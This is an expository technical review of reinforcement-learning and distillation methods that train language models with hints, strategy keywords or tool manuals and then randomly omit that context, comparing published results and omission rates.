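Suppose the success rate with a hint is s1 = 0.5. If the reliance is ρ = 1, the success rate without the hint must be at least 0.18. If ρ = 5, that minimum falls to 0.003. For a given s1, lower reliance therefore raises the guaranteed success rate without the hint.

The inequality describes a single model at one moment and doesn't predict what training will do. It also implies that reliance can't be low on a very hard problem with a useful hint. If s0 is 0.01 and s1 is 0.4, then ρ is at least log 40, or 3.7, whatever the hint contains. At that success rate, a better hint can lower only D. The model's correct answers with the hint then more closely resemble those it occasionally finds without one, which should help the training carry over to the plain prompt, although the proof doesn't establish that it will.

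### Training a model to write hints

In their method, HiLL, Xia and colleagues use reliance to train a second model, the hint writer, alongside the one that solves the problems. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed answers and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each valid hint. A hint is invalid if it breaks the required format, makes the prompt too long, or gives away the final answer or key intermediate results. Invalid hints receive a reward of −0.2, and the others receive:

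reward = (1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8) × e^(−r / 0.3)

p is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, and r is the reliance per token, averaged over the correct answers. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group at that success rate. The second is 1 when r is zero or negative and shrinks as r grows. GRPO compares the four hints and makes the better ones more probable. The rollouts from the best hint replace the failed group in the solver's update.

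Suppose one hint leads to one success in eight attempts, with a reliance of 0.05 per token, and another leads to four successes in eight, with a reliance of 0.2. The first factor is 0.656 for the less helpful hint and 0.992 for the more helpful one. The second factor is 0.846 for the less helpful hint and 0.513 for the more helpful one. Multiplying the factors gives the less helpful hint a reward of 0.556 and the more helpful one 0.509, so the hint writer learns to prefer the less helpful hint.

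Dividing by length stops the score from penalizing answers for being long, but the resulting score no longer carries the guarantee. A 500-token answer with a reliance of 0.05 per token has a total reliance of 25, so the inequality guarantees a plain success rate of only about one in a hundred billion. In practice, the score is useful for ranking hints, but it doesn't show that the skill will carry over.

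Xia and colleagues trained two solvers and measured their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks without hints:

| Solver | GRPO | SAGE | HiLL without the reliance factor | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of HiLL, because the GRPO and SAGE scores come from Liao and colleagues' paper. The reliance factor added 0.9 points for the smaller solver and 1.5 for the larger. Reliance stayed low with the factor but rose steadily during training without it. Xia and colleagues also varied the constant 0.3, which sets the penalty's severity. A harsher penalty lowered reliance but rescued fewer failed groups, and a milder one did the reverse. All three settings they tried on the smaller solver beat the version with no penalty. These scores have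 no error bars and come from each run's best checkpoint on the benchmarks, which tends to inflate every method's score.

The penalty also changed the hints themselves. One problem asks for the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint writer wrote 18 words suggesting that the solver express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, it wrote 108 words that defined the coordinates and laid out the equations to write. The solver succeeded in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

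Another example shows a weakness in the score. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25. The hint written under the penalty includes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and gives the result as "just above 25". Xia and colleagues present this as conceptual guidance, but it almost gives away the answer. A per-token average is poorly suited to catching such leaks, because copying a number changes the probability of only a few tokens in a long answer. The rule against revealing the answer should catch them, but it missed this one. The solver seems to have made little use of the leak, since it succeeded in only 13% of attempts.

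HiLL is also slower than ordinary GRPO. Each training step took about 3.8 times as long with the Llama solver and 2.6 times as long with the Qwen solver, which needed hints less often. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO with the same Qwen model.

### Why the most helpful hint may not be the best for training

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether it pays to train on the strategy keywords that help most. In one run, they took keywords from a small commercial model without ranking them and assigned them to rollouts at random. In another, they generated five keywords per problem and kept the two that most increased pass@16. In a third, the model being trained proposed its own keywords. They then measured single-attempt accuracy without keywords on two editions of AIME, an American competition, on the easier AMC, and on the hardest problems in a MATH test set:

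| Keywords in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.857 | 0.660 | 0.598 |
| Self-generated | 0.436 | 0.373 | 0.844 | 0.639 | 0.573 |
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0.444 | 0.367 | 0.749 | 0.668 | 0.557 |
| Most helpful | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.774 | 0.632 | 0.552 |

Random keywords beat the most helpful ones on all four benchmarks. Their gain over ordinary GRPO is less certain, because about two thirds of it comes from the AMC, which has only 40 problems, and the reported setup uses a single random seed. The difference of 0.005 between the most helpful keywords and no keywords is too small to mean much. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ranking keywords by helpfulness doesn't improve results than that training on the top-ranked ones worsens them.

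If keywords work mainly by varying the model's methods, as Lee and colleagues argue, ranking the keywords could reduce the benefit. The two most helpful keywords for a problem may point to similar methods, or to one the model already handles well, in which case rollouts that use them add little variety. A lack of variety could also explain the result for self-generated keywords, since a model tends to propose methods it already uses often. The ranking may also be unreliable, because 16 attempts give only a rough estimate of a keyword's effect.

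Reliance is a less likely explanation here, because a phrase like "Pythagorean theorem" reveals little of the solution. Reliance matters more for detailed hints, which can raise the success rate by supplying more of the solution. In both of HiLL's published examples, the hint written under the reliance penalty helped the solver less than the one written without it, but training with the penalty produced the better solver.

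Lee and colleagues also compared keywords with prefixes containing 5% to 25% of a worked solution. Averaged over the two AIME editions, the prefix score rose from 0.373 at 5% to 0.401 at 20% and then levelled off. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.406 and random keywords scored 0.438. Every problem in a run received the same fraction of its solution, so the experiment did not test choosing the shortest sufficient prefix for each problem. But it does show that a hint can be useful without containing any of the solution. The model that proposed the keywords failed all 16 of its attempts on about a third of a sample of 200 training problems.

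## Leaving the context out at random

A model that gets even a keyword as a hint on every training problem never practises the task as users will set it. Context dropout randomly leaves the privileged context out of some training prompts so that the model also practises without it. The omission rate, d, is the probability that a prompt omits its context; papers usually call it the dropout rate. At d = 0 every prompt includes its context, and at d = 1 the run is ordinary reinforcement learning on plain prompts.

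Context dropout randomly leaves out part of the prompt during training so that the model can't depend on it. It is named after dropout, an older technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each training step so that the other units can't depend on them.

### One training step in NudgeRL

Lee and colleagues use context dropout in NudgeRL, the method they developed for training with strategy keywords. Before training, a small commercial model proposes two keywords for each problem. For a sum over triples of integers whose total is even, it proposed "Generating functions" and "Parity of sums". Each training step then works as follows:

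1. Pick a problem and prepare eight copies of its prompt, one for each rollout.
2. For each copy, draw one of the two keywords at random.
3. Discard that keyword with probability d, which was 0.5 in the main runs.
4. Let the current model write one answer to each of the eight prompts.
5. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
6. Convert the scores into advantages, taking into account which keyword each rollout had, and update the model.

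At d = 0.5, a rollout has a 25% chance of getting each keyword and a 50% chance of getting none. A group of eight therefore has four plain rollouts on average, with exactly four in 27% of groups and between three and five in 71%.

If a rollout keeps its keyword, the prompt includes a short block containing the keyword and an instruction to follow it as the primary strategy. Otherwise, the whole block is left out. This detail is worth keeping when copying the method, because users will never send a prompt with an empty "Hint:" line.

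Lee and colleagues put only one keyword in each prompt because a model that sees several strategies at once may ignore some and repeat its usual one. To check the effect on variety, they compared eight answers written with keywords, four for each keyword, with eight written without, for each of 200 problems. The commercial model that proposes the keywords also sorted the answers by method, and by its sorting, those written with keywords were more varied. Omitting the keyword from some rollouts lets the model being trained try methods that neither keyword suggests. Lee and colleagues say this also steadies the group's statistics by balancing rollouts with and without keywords.

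### Choosing what to omit

NudgeRL randomly includes or omits the context separately for each rollout, so a group usually contains both guided and plain rollouts. The developer has to choose how to compare them.

Deciding once per group avoids that choice, because all the rollouts in a group then share a prompt and GRPO works unchanged. But an all-plain group on a hard problem will usually contribute nothing to the update. Agrawal and colleagues get a similar mix without randomness by including the plain and guided versions of each problem as separate prompts in the training set. Liao and colleagues also use one hint for a whole group, but they add it only when the model's rollouts on that problem have all been failing.

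If the context has several parts, a developer can omit some of them. Lu and colleagues remove skill files from the prompt in scheduled stages until none remain. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a random version for models that write code by filling in masked tokens. During training, the training program reveals only scattered tokens or whole units, such as statements, of a reference solution.

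Omitting parts of the context independently rarely produces a plain prompt. If the context has six sections and the program omits each with probability 0.5, all six are missing from only 1.6% of prompts, so the model gets used to partial help and rarely has to work without any. To make half of the prompts plain, the program would have to omit each section with probability 0.89. It is simpler to add a separate random decision about whether to remove all the sections at once.

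Omission can also take place inside the network. *Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout* (Lambert, Sener and Savarese, 2018) describes this approach for supervised learning, and predates the work on language models. The network computes internal features from the ordinary input x, then multiplies them by random noise. The privileged input x* controls only how strong the noise is. It can therefore affect how much the network relies on each feature for a given example, but it cannot directly supply the answer. When the model is in use, the developer turns the noise off and no longer needs x*.

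In *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020) tried this on an agent that had 100 moves to reach a goal in a grid of three connected rooms. The agent could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it. During training, the full map controlled the noise on the features of the agent's view. (The paper's formula and diagram agree on this, although one sentence in the text puts the noise on the features of the map.) The training objective also favored strong noise, which pushed the network to keep the noise on a feature low only where the task required it.

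Over five runs, this agent came closest to the performance of an agent that always saw the full map. It outperformed an agent that learned to reconstruct the map and one that learned to imitate a teacher with the map. Only this agent and the one that always saw the map consistently reached the goal from every starting position. Adding noise that didn't depend on the map gave no improvement over an ordinary agent, so the benefit came from the privileged information, not the noise itself.

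Kamienny and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which they changed the noise by hand over 3,000 episodes, and it performed poorly. This is some evidence against fixed schedules in this design, but little evidence about removing text from a prompt. It is also unclear how the successful version helped. A simple classifier could read the agent's position from that version's internal memory with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary agent, so better position tracking doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

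### Comparing guided and plain rollouts

When a group contains both guided and plain rollouts, the baseline determines which of them the update encourages. Suppose four of eight rollouts have the same keyword and three of those succeed, while the four plain rollouts all fail. Ordinary GRPO uses the whole group's average reward, 0.375, as the baseline for every rollout. The program can instead use separate baselines: the guided average of 0.75 for guided rollouts and the plain average of 0 for plain rollouts.

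NudgeRL uses a formula that can give more or less weight to how well each keyword works:

guided rollout: A = (r − m_k) + λ(m_k − m)

plain rollout: A = r − m

Here r is the rollout's reward, m_k is the average reward of the rollouts with the same keyword, and m is the average reward of the whole group. The difference r − m_k compares an answer with others written under the same keyword, and m_k − m compares that keyword's average with the group's. Lee and colleagues set λ to 1.1. At λ = 1, m_k cancels out and the formula becomes the ordinary GRPO comparison.

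The table shows the advantages for the example before the program normalizes them:

| Rollouts | Shared baseline | Separate baselines | NudgeRL, λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 guided successes | +0.625 | +0.25 | +0.6625 |
| 1 guided failure | −0.375 | −0.75 | −0.3375 |
| 4 plain failures | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |

With the shared baseline, a guided success gets +0.625, of which 0.25 is for doing better than the average guided answer and 0.375 is for having the keyword. The model didn't choose the keyword, so it learns nothing about how to answer from the 0.375. Separate baselines remove that part, and the one guided failure then gets the strongest push.

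None of the three calculations gives the plain prompt a positive example. All the successes came from guided prompts, and the update makes them more probable under those prompts. The shared baseline and NudgeRL's formula also make four wrong answers to the plain prompt less probable, without favoring a right one. If the model could never succeed from the plain prompt, these penalties would cancel out over many groups, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the update can't lower them all. With separate baselines, the plain rollouts have no effect. NudgeRL adds a loss that applies the guided rollouts' advantages to the same answers under the plain prompt, partly because the plain prompt can otherwise be left without positive examples.

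The baseline also affects how much the model learns from a rare plain success. Suppose one of the four plain rollouts now succeeds. After normalization, a shared baseline gives it an advantage of +1.00, whereas a baseline and standard deviation calculated from the plain rollouts alone give it +1.73. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) argue that guided successes inflate a shared baseline and so reduce the credit for succeeding without help.

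SKILLC is a method for training models to act without the skill files they had in training. Lin and colleagues tested it on the same text-based game of household chores that Lu and colleagues used, and on a simulated online shop. For each task that still uses a skill file, the model makes some attempts with the file and some without in the same update. The advantage then combines both kinds of comparison:

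plain rollout: A = shared + 0.4 × (separate + C)

guided rollout: A = shared + 0.4 × (separate − C)

"Shared" and "separate" are the normalized advantages under each kind of baseline. The correction C grows with the gap between guided and plain success rates, and falls to zero when the gap closes. The formula adds C to plain failures as well as plain successes, although Lin and colleagues describe it as extra credit for succeeding without the skill. In the earlier group where all four plain rollouts fail, if C equals the full gap of 0.75 and the rest of the batch has similar rewards, each plain failure gets an advantage of about −0.47, compared with −0.77 from the shared comparison alone. This reduces the penalty, but the plain prompt still has no positive example.

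In the household game, models trained with SKILLC succeeded in 90.6% of test tasks without skill files. The success rate was 88.4% when Lin and colleagues normalized guided and plain rollouts together instead of separately, and 87.3% when they used only one kind of prompt per task in each update. The test with one kind of prompt comes closest to comparing omission per group with omission within a group. But it also removes the correction, because the program can no longer measure the gap, so separating the prompts may not account for the whole drop. Each figure is an average of five runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied.

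Separate baselines can fail in small groups. With two keywords and d = 0.5, a given keyword appears in exactly one of eight rollouts in 27% of groups. That rollout is its own baseline, so its advantage is zero whether it succeeds or fails. NudgeRL's formula avoids this because it still compares the rollout with the average of the whole group. Separate baselines therefore make most sense when the context greatly changes the success rate and each kind of prompt has several rollouts.

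Lee and colleagues prove that when 0 < λ ≤ 2, a success always gets a higher advantage than a failure in the same group. Within that range, λ affects only the order of rollouts with equal rewards. A value above 1 favors successes under keywords that often work, and a value below 1 favors those under keywords that seldom do. On four mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 0.556 with λ = 0.9, 0.567 with λ = 1.0 and 0.598 with λ = 1.1.

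The jump from 0.567 to 0.598 is surprisingly large, given that raising λ from 1.0 to 1.1 changes an advantage by at most 0.1 before normalization, and by only 0.0375 in the example. Part of the difference is probably due to chance, since only one random seed was used.

### A model can tell which prompt it has

A language model trained on a mix of guided and plain prompts can still learn a separate behaviour for each, because the prompt itself shows whether there is a hint. The model could copy steps when the prompt includes part of a solution and keep failing as before when it doesn't.

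If the two behaviours shared no parameters, the model could learn to answer the plain prompt only from successful plain rollouts. At a plain success rate of 0.01, a group with four plain rollouts has a 3.9% chance of including at least one plain success, compared with 7.7% for a group with eight. Giving half of the rollouts a hint would therefore be worse than giving no hints.

Leaving the context out can help only if guided training also changes parameters that affect plain answers, or if some plain rollouts succeed. The first can lead to the second, as in Qu and colleagues' explanation of POPE. If guided training raises the plain success rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of groups with at least one success among their four plain rollouts rises from 3.9% to 34%.

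Lee and colleagues recorded the average rewards of guided and plain rollouts separately during training, and the two rose together. The plain average was sometimes higher, so the model wasn't depending on the keywords. The researchers attribute the shared rise to the extra loss on the plain prompt. This is also a fairly easy case, because keywords give the model little to depend on.

Skill files give more help, and the model's behaviour with and without them can differ for longer. Lin and colleagues tracked a model trained with SKILL0, Lu and colleagues' method, in which all the rollouts for a task share one kind of prompt within an update. Throughout training, the model did substantially better with skill files than without them. With SKILLC, this gap closed about halfway through training, and by the end the model did slightly better without the files. The share of guided rollouts also fell,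 because SKILLC sets it from the measured gap.

Success without the skill files was also higher with SKILLC than with SKILL0, so the gap did not close only because the model had become worse at using the files. It was 90.6% against 85.9% in the household game, and 74.0% against 70.9% in the online shop. In the household game, success without the files rose from 55.5% to 88.9% on tasks that involve two objects, but fell from 100% to 88.5% on the simplest pick-up tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to the gap being too small on tasks the model already did well, which gave a weak signal and meant the program could withdraw the skill too early. Each training step with SKILLC took 21–26% longer than with ordinary GRPO without skills.

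### Results from training on both prompts

Lee and colleagues' main comparison is between NudgeRL and their own GRPO runs with different group sizes. Both methods use the same 4-billion-parameter model and are tested without keywords on five mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model's average single-attempt score was 0.402.

| Method | Rollouts per problem | Average score | Tokens (millions) | Compute (10^18 operations) |
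|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.454 | 10.8 | 0.342 |
| GRPO | 16 | 0.470 | 22.0 | 0.701 |
| GRPO | 32 | 0.487 | 44.7 | 1.421 |
| NudgeRL | 8 | 0.489 | 9.0 | 0.492 |

With 8 rollouts per problem, NudgeRL matched GRPO with 32 while using about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the compute. Writing the keywords took only 125,000 tokens, which the table includes. At 8 rollouts each, NudgeRL's answers were shorter, so it used fewer tokens than GRPO, but it needed 44% more compute because its extra loss requires processing every answer a second time under the plain prompt.

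The scores of 0.489 and 0.487 are effectively a tie. GRPO with 32 rollouts did better on three of the five benchmarks, and NudgeRL on the two editions of AIME, which have 30 problems each. The scores were also close with a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, where NudgeRL scored 0.285 and the best GRPO run 0.281. NudgeRL had a clearer lead on a programming benchmark, where it scored 0.335 and GRPO with 64 rollouts scored 0.317.

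One AIME problem, finding the area of a quadrilateral, illustrates how the keywords may help. The shoelace formula gives that area directly from the corners' coordinates. In 32 attempts, the model trained with GRPO used the formula once and never reached the right answer. The model trained with NudgeRL used it far more often and solved the problem six times. Lee and colleagues picked this problem because only their model had solved it, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

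These results are for NudgeRL as a whole, which combines keywords, omission, the advantage formula and the extra loss. Lee and colleagues also varied the omission rate alone, and 0.5 scored best of the values they tried. The runs lasted only 500 steps and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

Le and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of adding plain prompts by training jointly on four guided and four plain answers per question. This is equivalent to d = 0.5, except that the split was fixed rather than random. They calculated advantages separately for the guided and plain answers. The steering vector didn't affect the model's own updates, so the scores without it show what joint training achieved by itself.

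Compared with training with a hint in every prompt, joint training narrowed the context gap by 22% for the smaller Qwen model, to 21.33 points, and by 25% for the larger one, to 8.13 points. Part of the remaining gap comes from the information in the hint, and no training on plain prompts could remove that part.

The guided and plain updates change the same parameters, so improving performance on guided prompts can worsen it on plain ones. Le and colleagues say the updates don't compete because their advantages are independent. Separate advantages do prevent guided scores from affecting the plain baseline, but they don't prevent this tradeoff.

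In tests without hints, all four jointly trained models had a higher average pass@8 than models that always had a hint in training, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, on both the competition problems and the two other benchmarks. They also scored 0.1 to 4.1 points higher than models trained with ordinary GRPO. The exception was AIME 2024, where all four scored 0.75 to 2.16 points below ordinary GRPO, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

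## Setting how often the context is left out

A developer who uses context dropout has to choose the omission rate, d. A low rate keeps the context in most rollouts, so more of them succeed, but the model gets less practice at the task as users will present it, without the context. Published experiments have found the best results at rates as different as 0.5 and 0.9, partly because they omitted different kinds of context for different purposes. Other methods change the rate during training, either on a schedule or in response to the model's successes.

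### How much omission it takes to discourage a shortcut

Agrawal and colleagues' example of a shortcut that works only with the hint can show why one rate doesn't suit every task. The calculation below extends their example and does not come from their paper. The shortcut always succeeds with the hint and never without it, the robust method succeeds with probability β either way, and the model chooses the shortcut with probability θ under both prompts. If the program omits the hint with probability d, the average reward is:

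mixed objective = d(1 − θ)β + (1 − d)[θ + (1 − θ)β] = β + θ(1 − d − β)

A model that switches to the shortcut gains 1 − β on guided prompts and loses β on plain ones. The gain outweighs the loss unless guided prompts are rare enough, so training favors the robust method only when:

d > 1 − β

The program has to omit the hint from more than 70% of prompts if the robust method succeeds 30% of the time, and from more than 98% if it succeeds 2% of the time.

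The second case is difficult because the model also needs hints most there. At β = 0.02, only 15% of groups of eight plain rollouts contain a success, even if the model always uses the robust method. But at d = 0.98, 85% of groups of eight contain no guided rollout, so the run is close to ordinary training on plain prompts. Hard tasks need both more hints and more omission, which no single rate can provide.

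A weaker hint eases the conflict. Suppose the shortcut succeeds with probability h when the hint is present, instead of always. The threshold then becomes 1 − β/h:

| Success rate of the robust method (β) | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | any rate |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the top right cell, the shortcut is worse than the robust method even with the hint, so training does not favor it. On the hardest tasks, weakening the shortcut lowers the threshold only slightly. The threshold falls more if the hint also improves the robust method. If both methods work equally well with the hint, omitting it at any rate above zero favors the robust method.

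These thresholds are for the average reward, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the program divides separately for plain and guided rollouts, rare plain successes get more weight. With β = 0.02, θ = 0.2 and very large groups, the threshold drops from 0.98 to about 0.94.

There is no threshold if the model can tell guided prompts from plain ones and choose a method for each. Using the shortcut on guided prompts then doesn't hurt its performance on plain ones, and the rate matters only because it determines how much the model trains on plain prompts.

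Real models probably fall between these two cases, since they can see whether a hint is present but use the same parameters either way. The threshold is therefore more useful as a warning than as a rate to use. If a hint makes copying easy and the task is hard, leaving the hint out half the time may not be enough.

### Fixed rates with strategy keywords

Lee and colleagues trained NudgeRL, their method based on strategy keywords, at four omission rates. They then measured single-attempt accuracy without keywords on the two AIME editions, the AMC and the hardest problems in a MATH test set. The last column shows ordinary GRPO, which uses no keywords:

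| Benchmark | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.418 | 0.461 | 0.482 | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| MATH | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.598 | 0.566 | 0.557 |

Of the four rates, 0.5 scored highest and 0 scored lowest on every benchmark. Always showing a keyword (a rate of 0) gave a lower average than never showing one, even though a keyword reveals almost nothing of the solution. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the model then explores only the methods the keywords name. If neither of a problem's two keywords suits it, no rollout in the group can use a different method.

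At high rates, the keywords have too little influence. With d = 0.75, 10% of groups of eight contain no rollout with keywords, and with d = 0.25, 10% contain no plain rollout. At d = 0.5, each of these happens in only 0.4% of groups, so nearly every group contains both kinds of rollout.

The size of the advantage at 0.5 is much less certain than its direction. Lee and colleagues list a single random seed, so the table compares single runs. Some of their other experiments give a rough idea of the noise. They trained GRPO with five different limits, from 0.20 to 0.36, on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The average score stayed between 0.557 and 0.566, but the AMC score ranged from 0.749 to 0.845. About half of the lead that 0.5 has over 0.75 comes from the AMC.

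There is also reason to suspect that the run at 0.5 was lucky. Its scores appear in all of Lee and colleagues' experiments that vary one setting of NudgeRL at a time. Those experiments include nine other runs, which change the omission rate, the source of the keywords, the advantage formula or the weight of the extra loss. The nine runs averaged between 0.536 and 0.573, compared with 0.598 for the original. The original settings may really be the best in every respect. But if chance raised that run's score by about 0.02, it raised the apparent benefit of a 0.5 rate by the same amount.

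Without that run, the rates of 0.25 and 0.75 are nearly tied and only slightly ahead of GRPO, while a rate of 0 is 0.02 behind GRPO. The experiment is therefore fair evidence for omitting the keyword some of the time, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

The four NudgeRL runs also included the method's extra loss under the plain prompt, so the model received some training on plain prompts even at a rate of 0. The best rate could be different for a method without this loss, and Lee and colleagues did not test other rates without it.

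### Omitting tool manuals from a student's prompt

Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Memento No More* that a much higher rate worked best. They wanted an agent that didn't need a long prompt for every task, so they used context distillation to move the prompt's contents into the model's parameters. In this method, a student without the context learns to match the outputs of a teacher that has it.

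The agent is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At each step of a task, it writes some reasoning and a piece of Python code, then sees the result of running the code. Alakuijala and colleagues tested it on 1,076 tasks from ToolQA, whose questions require looking things up in databases, documents and graphs, and on 286 tasks from OfficeBench, which covers work with email, calendars and office documents. The agent had nine tools for ToolQA and 20 for OfficeBench.

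The hints are tool documentation and advice on good practice, including worked examples. When the prompt contained only the hints for the current kind of task, the untrained model succeeded in 96.9% of ToolQA tasks. When it contained the hints for every kind of task, as it would if nobody knew in advance what users would ask, the model succeeded in 88.4%. Privileged context here therefore includes knowing which hints are relevant.

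Training runs in rounds. In the first, the untrained model attempts each training task several times with the relevant hints, and the program records every step. This gave 7,107 examples for ToolQA and 3,415 for OfficeBench. A copy of the model then learns to reproduce the teacher's probability for each possible next token, but with most of the hints missing from its prompt. The program leaves out each section of the hints independently, with probability 0.9.

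In later rounds, the trained model attempts the training tasks without hints. The researchers read some of the failures and describe each kind of mistake, such as not printing a value before using it. Another language model finds every step with that mistake, and the program adds a corrective hint to the end of that step's prompt. The current model writes new actions using the hint, and its next version learns to produce those actions without the hint. The whole process required 32 corrective hints and about 8 hours of human work for ToolQA, and 24 hints and about 10 hours for OfficeBench.

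| Agent | ToolQA (%) | OfficeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, relevant hints only | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| Untrained, all hints | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| After round 1, no hints | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| After round 2, no hints | 95.7 | 87.3 |
| After round 3, no hints | 97.9 | 90.3 |

After three rounds, the agent did about as well without hints as the untrained model did with exactly the right hints. On ToolQA, the average input per task fell from about 75,000 tokens to 5,600, and the time per task fell from 340 seconds to 90.

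The training carried over unevenly to other kinds of task. Alakuijala and colleagues trained agents on pairs of ToolQA databases and tested them on others. The agents averaged 76.7% success on questions about Airbnb listings, compared with 50.3% for the untrained model given only the tool documentation. On questions about flights, they averaged 46.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 49.4%.

They compared four omission rates in the opening round. The table gives success without hints on OfficeBench, by the number of applications a task requires, and on one group of ToolQA questions, called Agenda. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors over three trials:

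| Test tasks | Rate 1.0 | Rate 0.9 | Rate 0.7 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench, 1 application | 80.8 ± 3.2 | 81.7 ± 3.9 | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 76.3 ± 3.9 |
| OfficeBench, 2 applications | 88.9 ± 2.1 | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 79.0 ± 4.5 | 86.4 ± 2.5 |
| OfficeBench, 3 applications | 69.9 ± 2.2 | 80.6 ± 6.7 | 72.0 ± 7.1 | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| OfficeBench average | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 82.8 ± 3.2 | 76.4 ± 1.7 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
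| ToolQA Agenda | 84.9 ± 2.9 | 94.4 ± 2.1 | 87.3 ± 2.9 | 77.8 ± 2.9 |

The rate of 0.9 also gave the highest average over all six groups of ToolQA questions, at 91.8%, compared with 88.7% for a rate of 0.7. On OfficeBench, its lead over a rate of 1.0 is only about one standard error and comes almost entirely from the tasks with three applications. The difference is clearer on the Agenda questions, at 9.5 points. If the trials are repeated tests of the same trained agent, the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

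Alakuijala and colleagues suggest three reasons for keeping a few sections of the hints. The model continues to attend to new information in its prompt. It sees a different version of each example on every pass through the data. It can learn the guidance a piece at a time, which may make it less likely to memorize accidental patterns.

Attention to the prompt is especially important in this method because the student from one round becomes the teacher in the next. A model that had learned to ignore hints would write poor corrections in round 2. The comparison of rates covers only round 1 and tests the agents without hints, so it doesn't show whether the rate affected their ability to use hints. Training at the 0.9 rate barely changed the agents' scores on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks, which test general skills, but Alakuijala and colleagues don't report these scores for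 other rates.

### Why 0.5 and 0.9 are not rival answers

These two experiments define the rate differently. NudgeRL leaves out the whole context with probability 0.5, while the distillation experiment leaves out each section with probability 0.9. If the hints have six sections, the student sees none of them in only 53% of its prompts, which is close to NudgeRL's figure. With ten sections, the share is 35%. With six sections and a per-section rate of 0.7, the share is 12%, and at 0.5 it is less than 2%. The poor scores at lower rates could therefore mean that the student got too little practice without hints.

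Omission also does much more harm in reinforcement learning than in distillation. When NudgeRL leaves out a keyword, the model must write its answer without that help, and the rollout may fail as a result. In distillation, the teacher has already written its answers with all the relevant hints available. Removing a section from the student's prompt doesn't change those answers, so the student still has a target for every token. This is why even an omission rate of 1.0 gives good results in distillation, whereas NudgeRL would never use the keywords at that rate.

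Finally, the contexts have different uses. A keyword varies the model's methods, and the model doesn't need to remember it afterwards, whereas a tool manual contains facts the agent must know later, such as function names and arguments. The student has to recall those facts to match the teacher, and it practises this only when they are missing from its prompt.

### Withdrawing the context gradually

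Leaving the context out at a fixed rate is a compromise between the start of training, when the model needs help, and the end, when it should manage alone. The alternative is to start with a low rate and raise it. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on an artificial translation task, using supervised learning, in which the model learns from correct answers rather than from its own attempts.

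The task resembles a cipher in which the model translates a string of 20 to 40 characters in five steps. Each step moves every character one place to the left, with the first going to the end, and then replaces each pair of characters using a phrasebook. The alphabet has eight characters, so a phrasebook has 64 rules. The model has to give the final string without writing out the intermediate ones. Each character in the answer depends on ten characters of the input, which makes the phrasebooks very hard to work out from inputs and answers alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the task, the number of examples needed to do this grows exponentially with the number of steps.

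They first taught a 3-billion-parameter model to translate with many random phrasebooks in its prompt, so that it could use whatever rules it was given. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained the model to translate with that set, placing rules in the prompt but never training the model to write them out. The main comparison used these schedules:

| Schedule | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|
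| No context | None |
| Fixed | The rules the translation needs, each omitted with probability 0.2 |
| Annealed | The needed rules plus some unneeded ones, with the omission rate rising from 0 to 1 over the first 60% of training and then staying at 1 |
| No omission | All the rules the translation needs, throughout |

In tests without rules in the prompt, the annealed schedule needed the fewest training examples, followed by the fixed one. Both needed roughly a tenth as many examples as training with no context. When the rules were always in the prompt, the model didn't learn to translate without them.

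It is surprising that the fixed schedule worked, because the model almost certainly never saw a plain prompt. A translation uses roughly 50 to 90 different rules, and a 20% rate would almost never remove all of them. Yet given enough examples, the model translated perfectly with every rule missing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it learned the rules one at a time and could then combine them. They also found that it learned only the rules whose absence made its training answers worse.

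This result qualifies the advice to leave out the whole context at once. If the context is a list of separate facts and every missing fact causes an error, leaving out each fact at a low rate can be enough. But if the context is a worked solution, the model can often reconstruct a missing line from the lines around it, so leaving out single lines at random would give it little practice at finding the solution.

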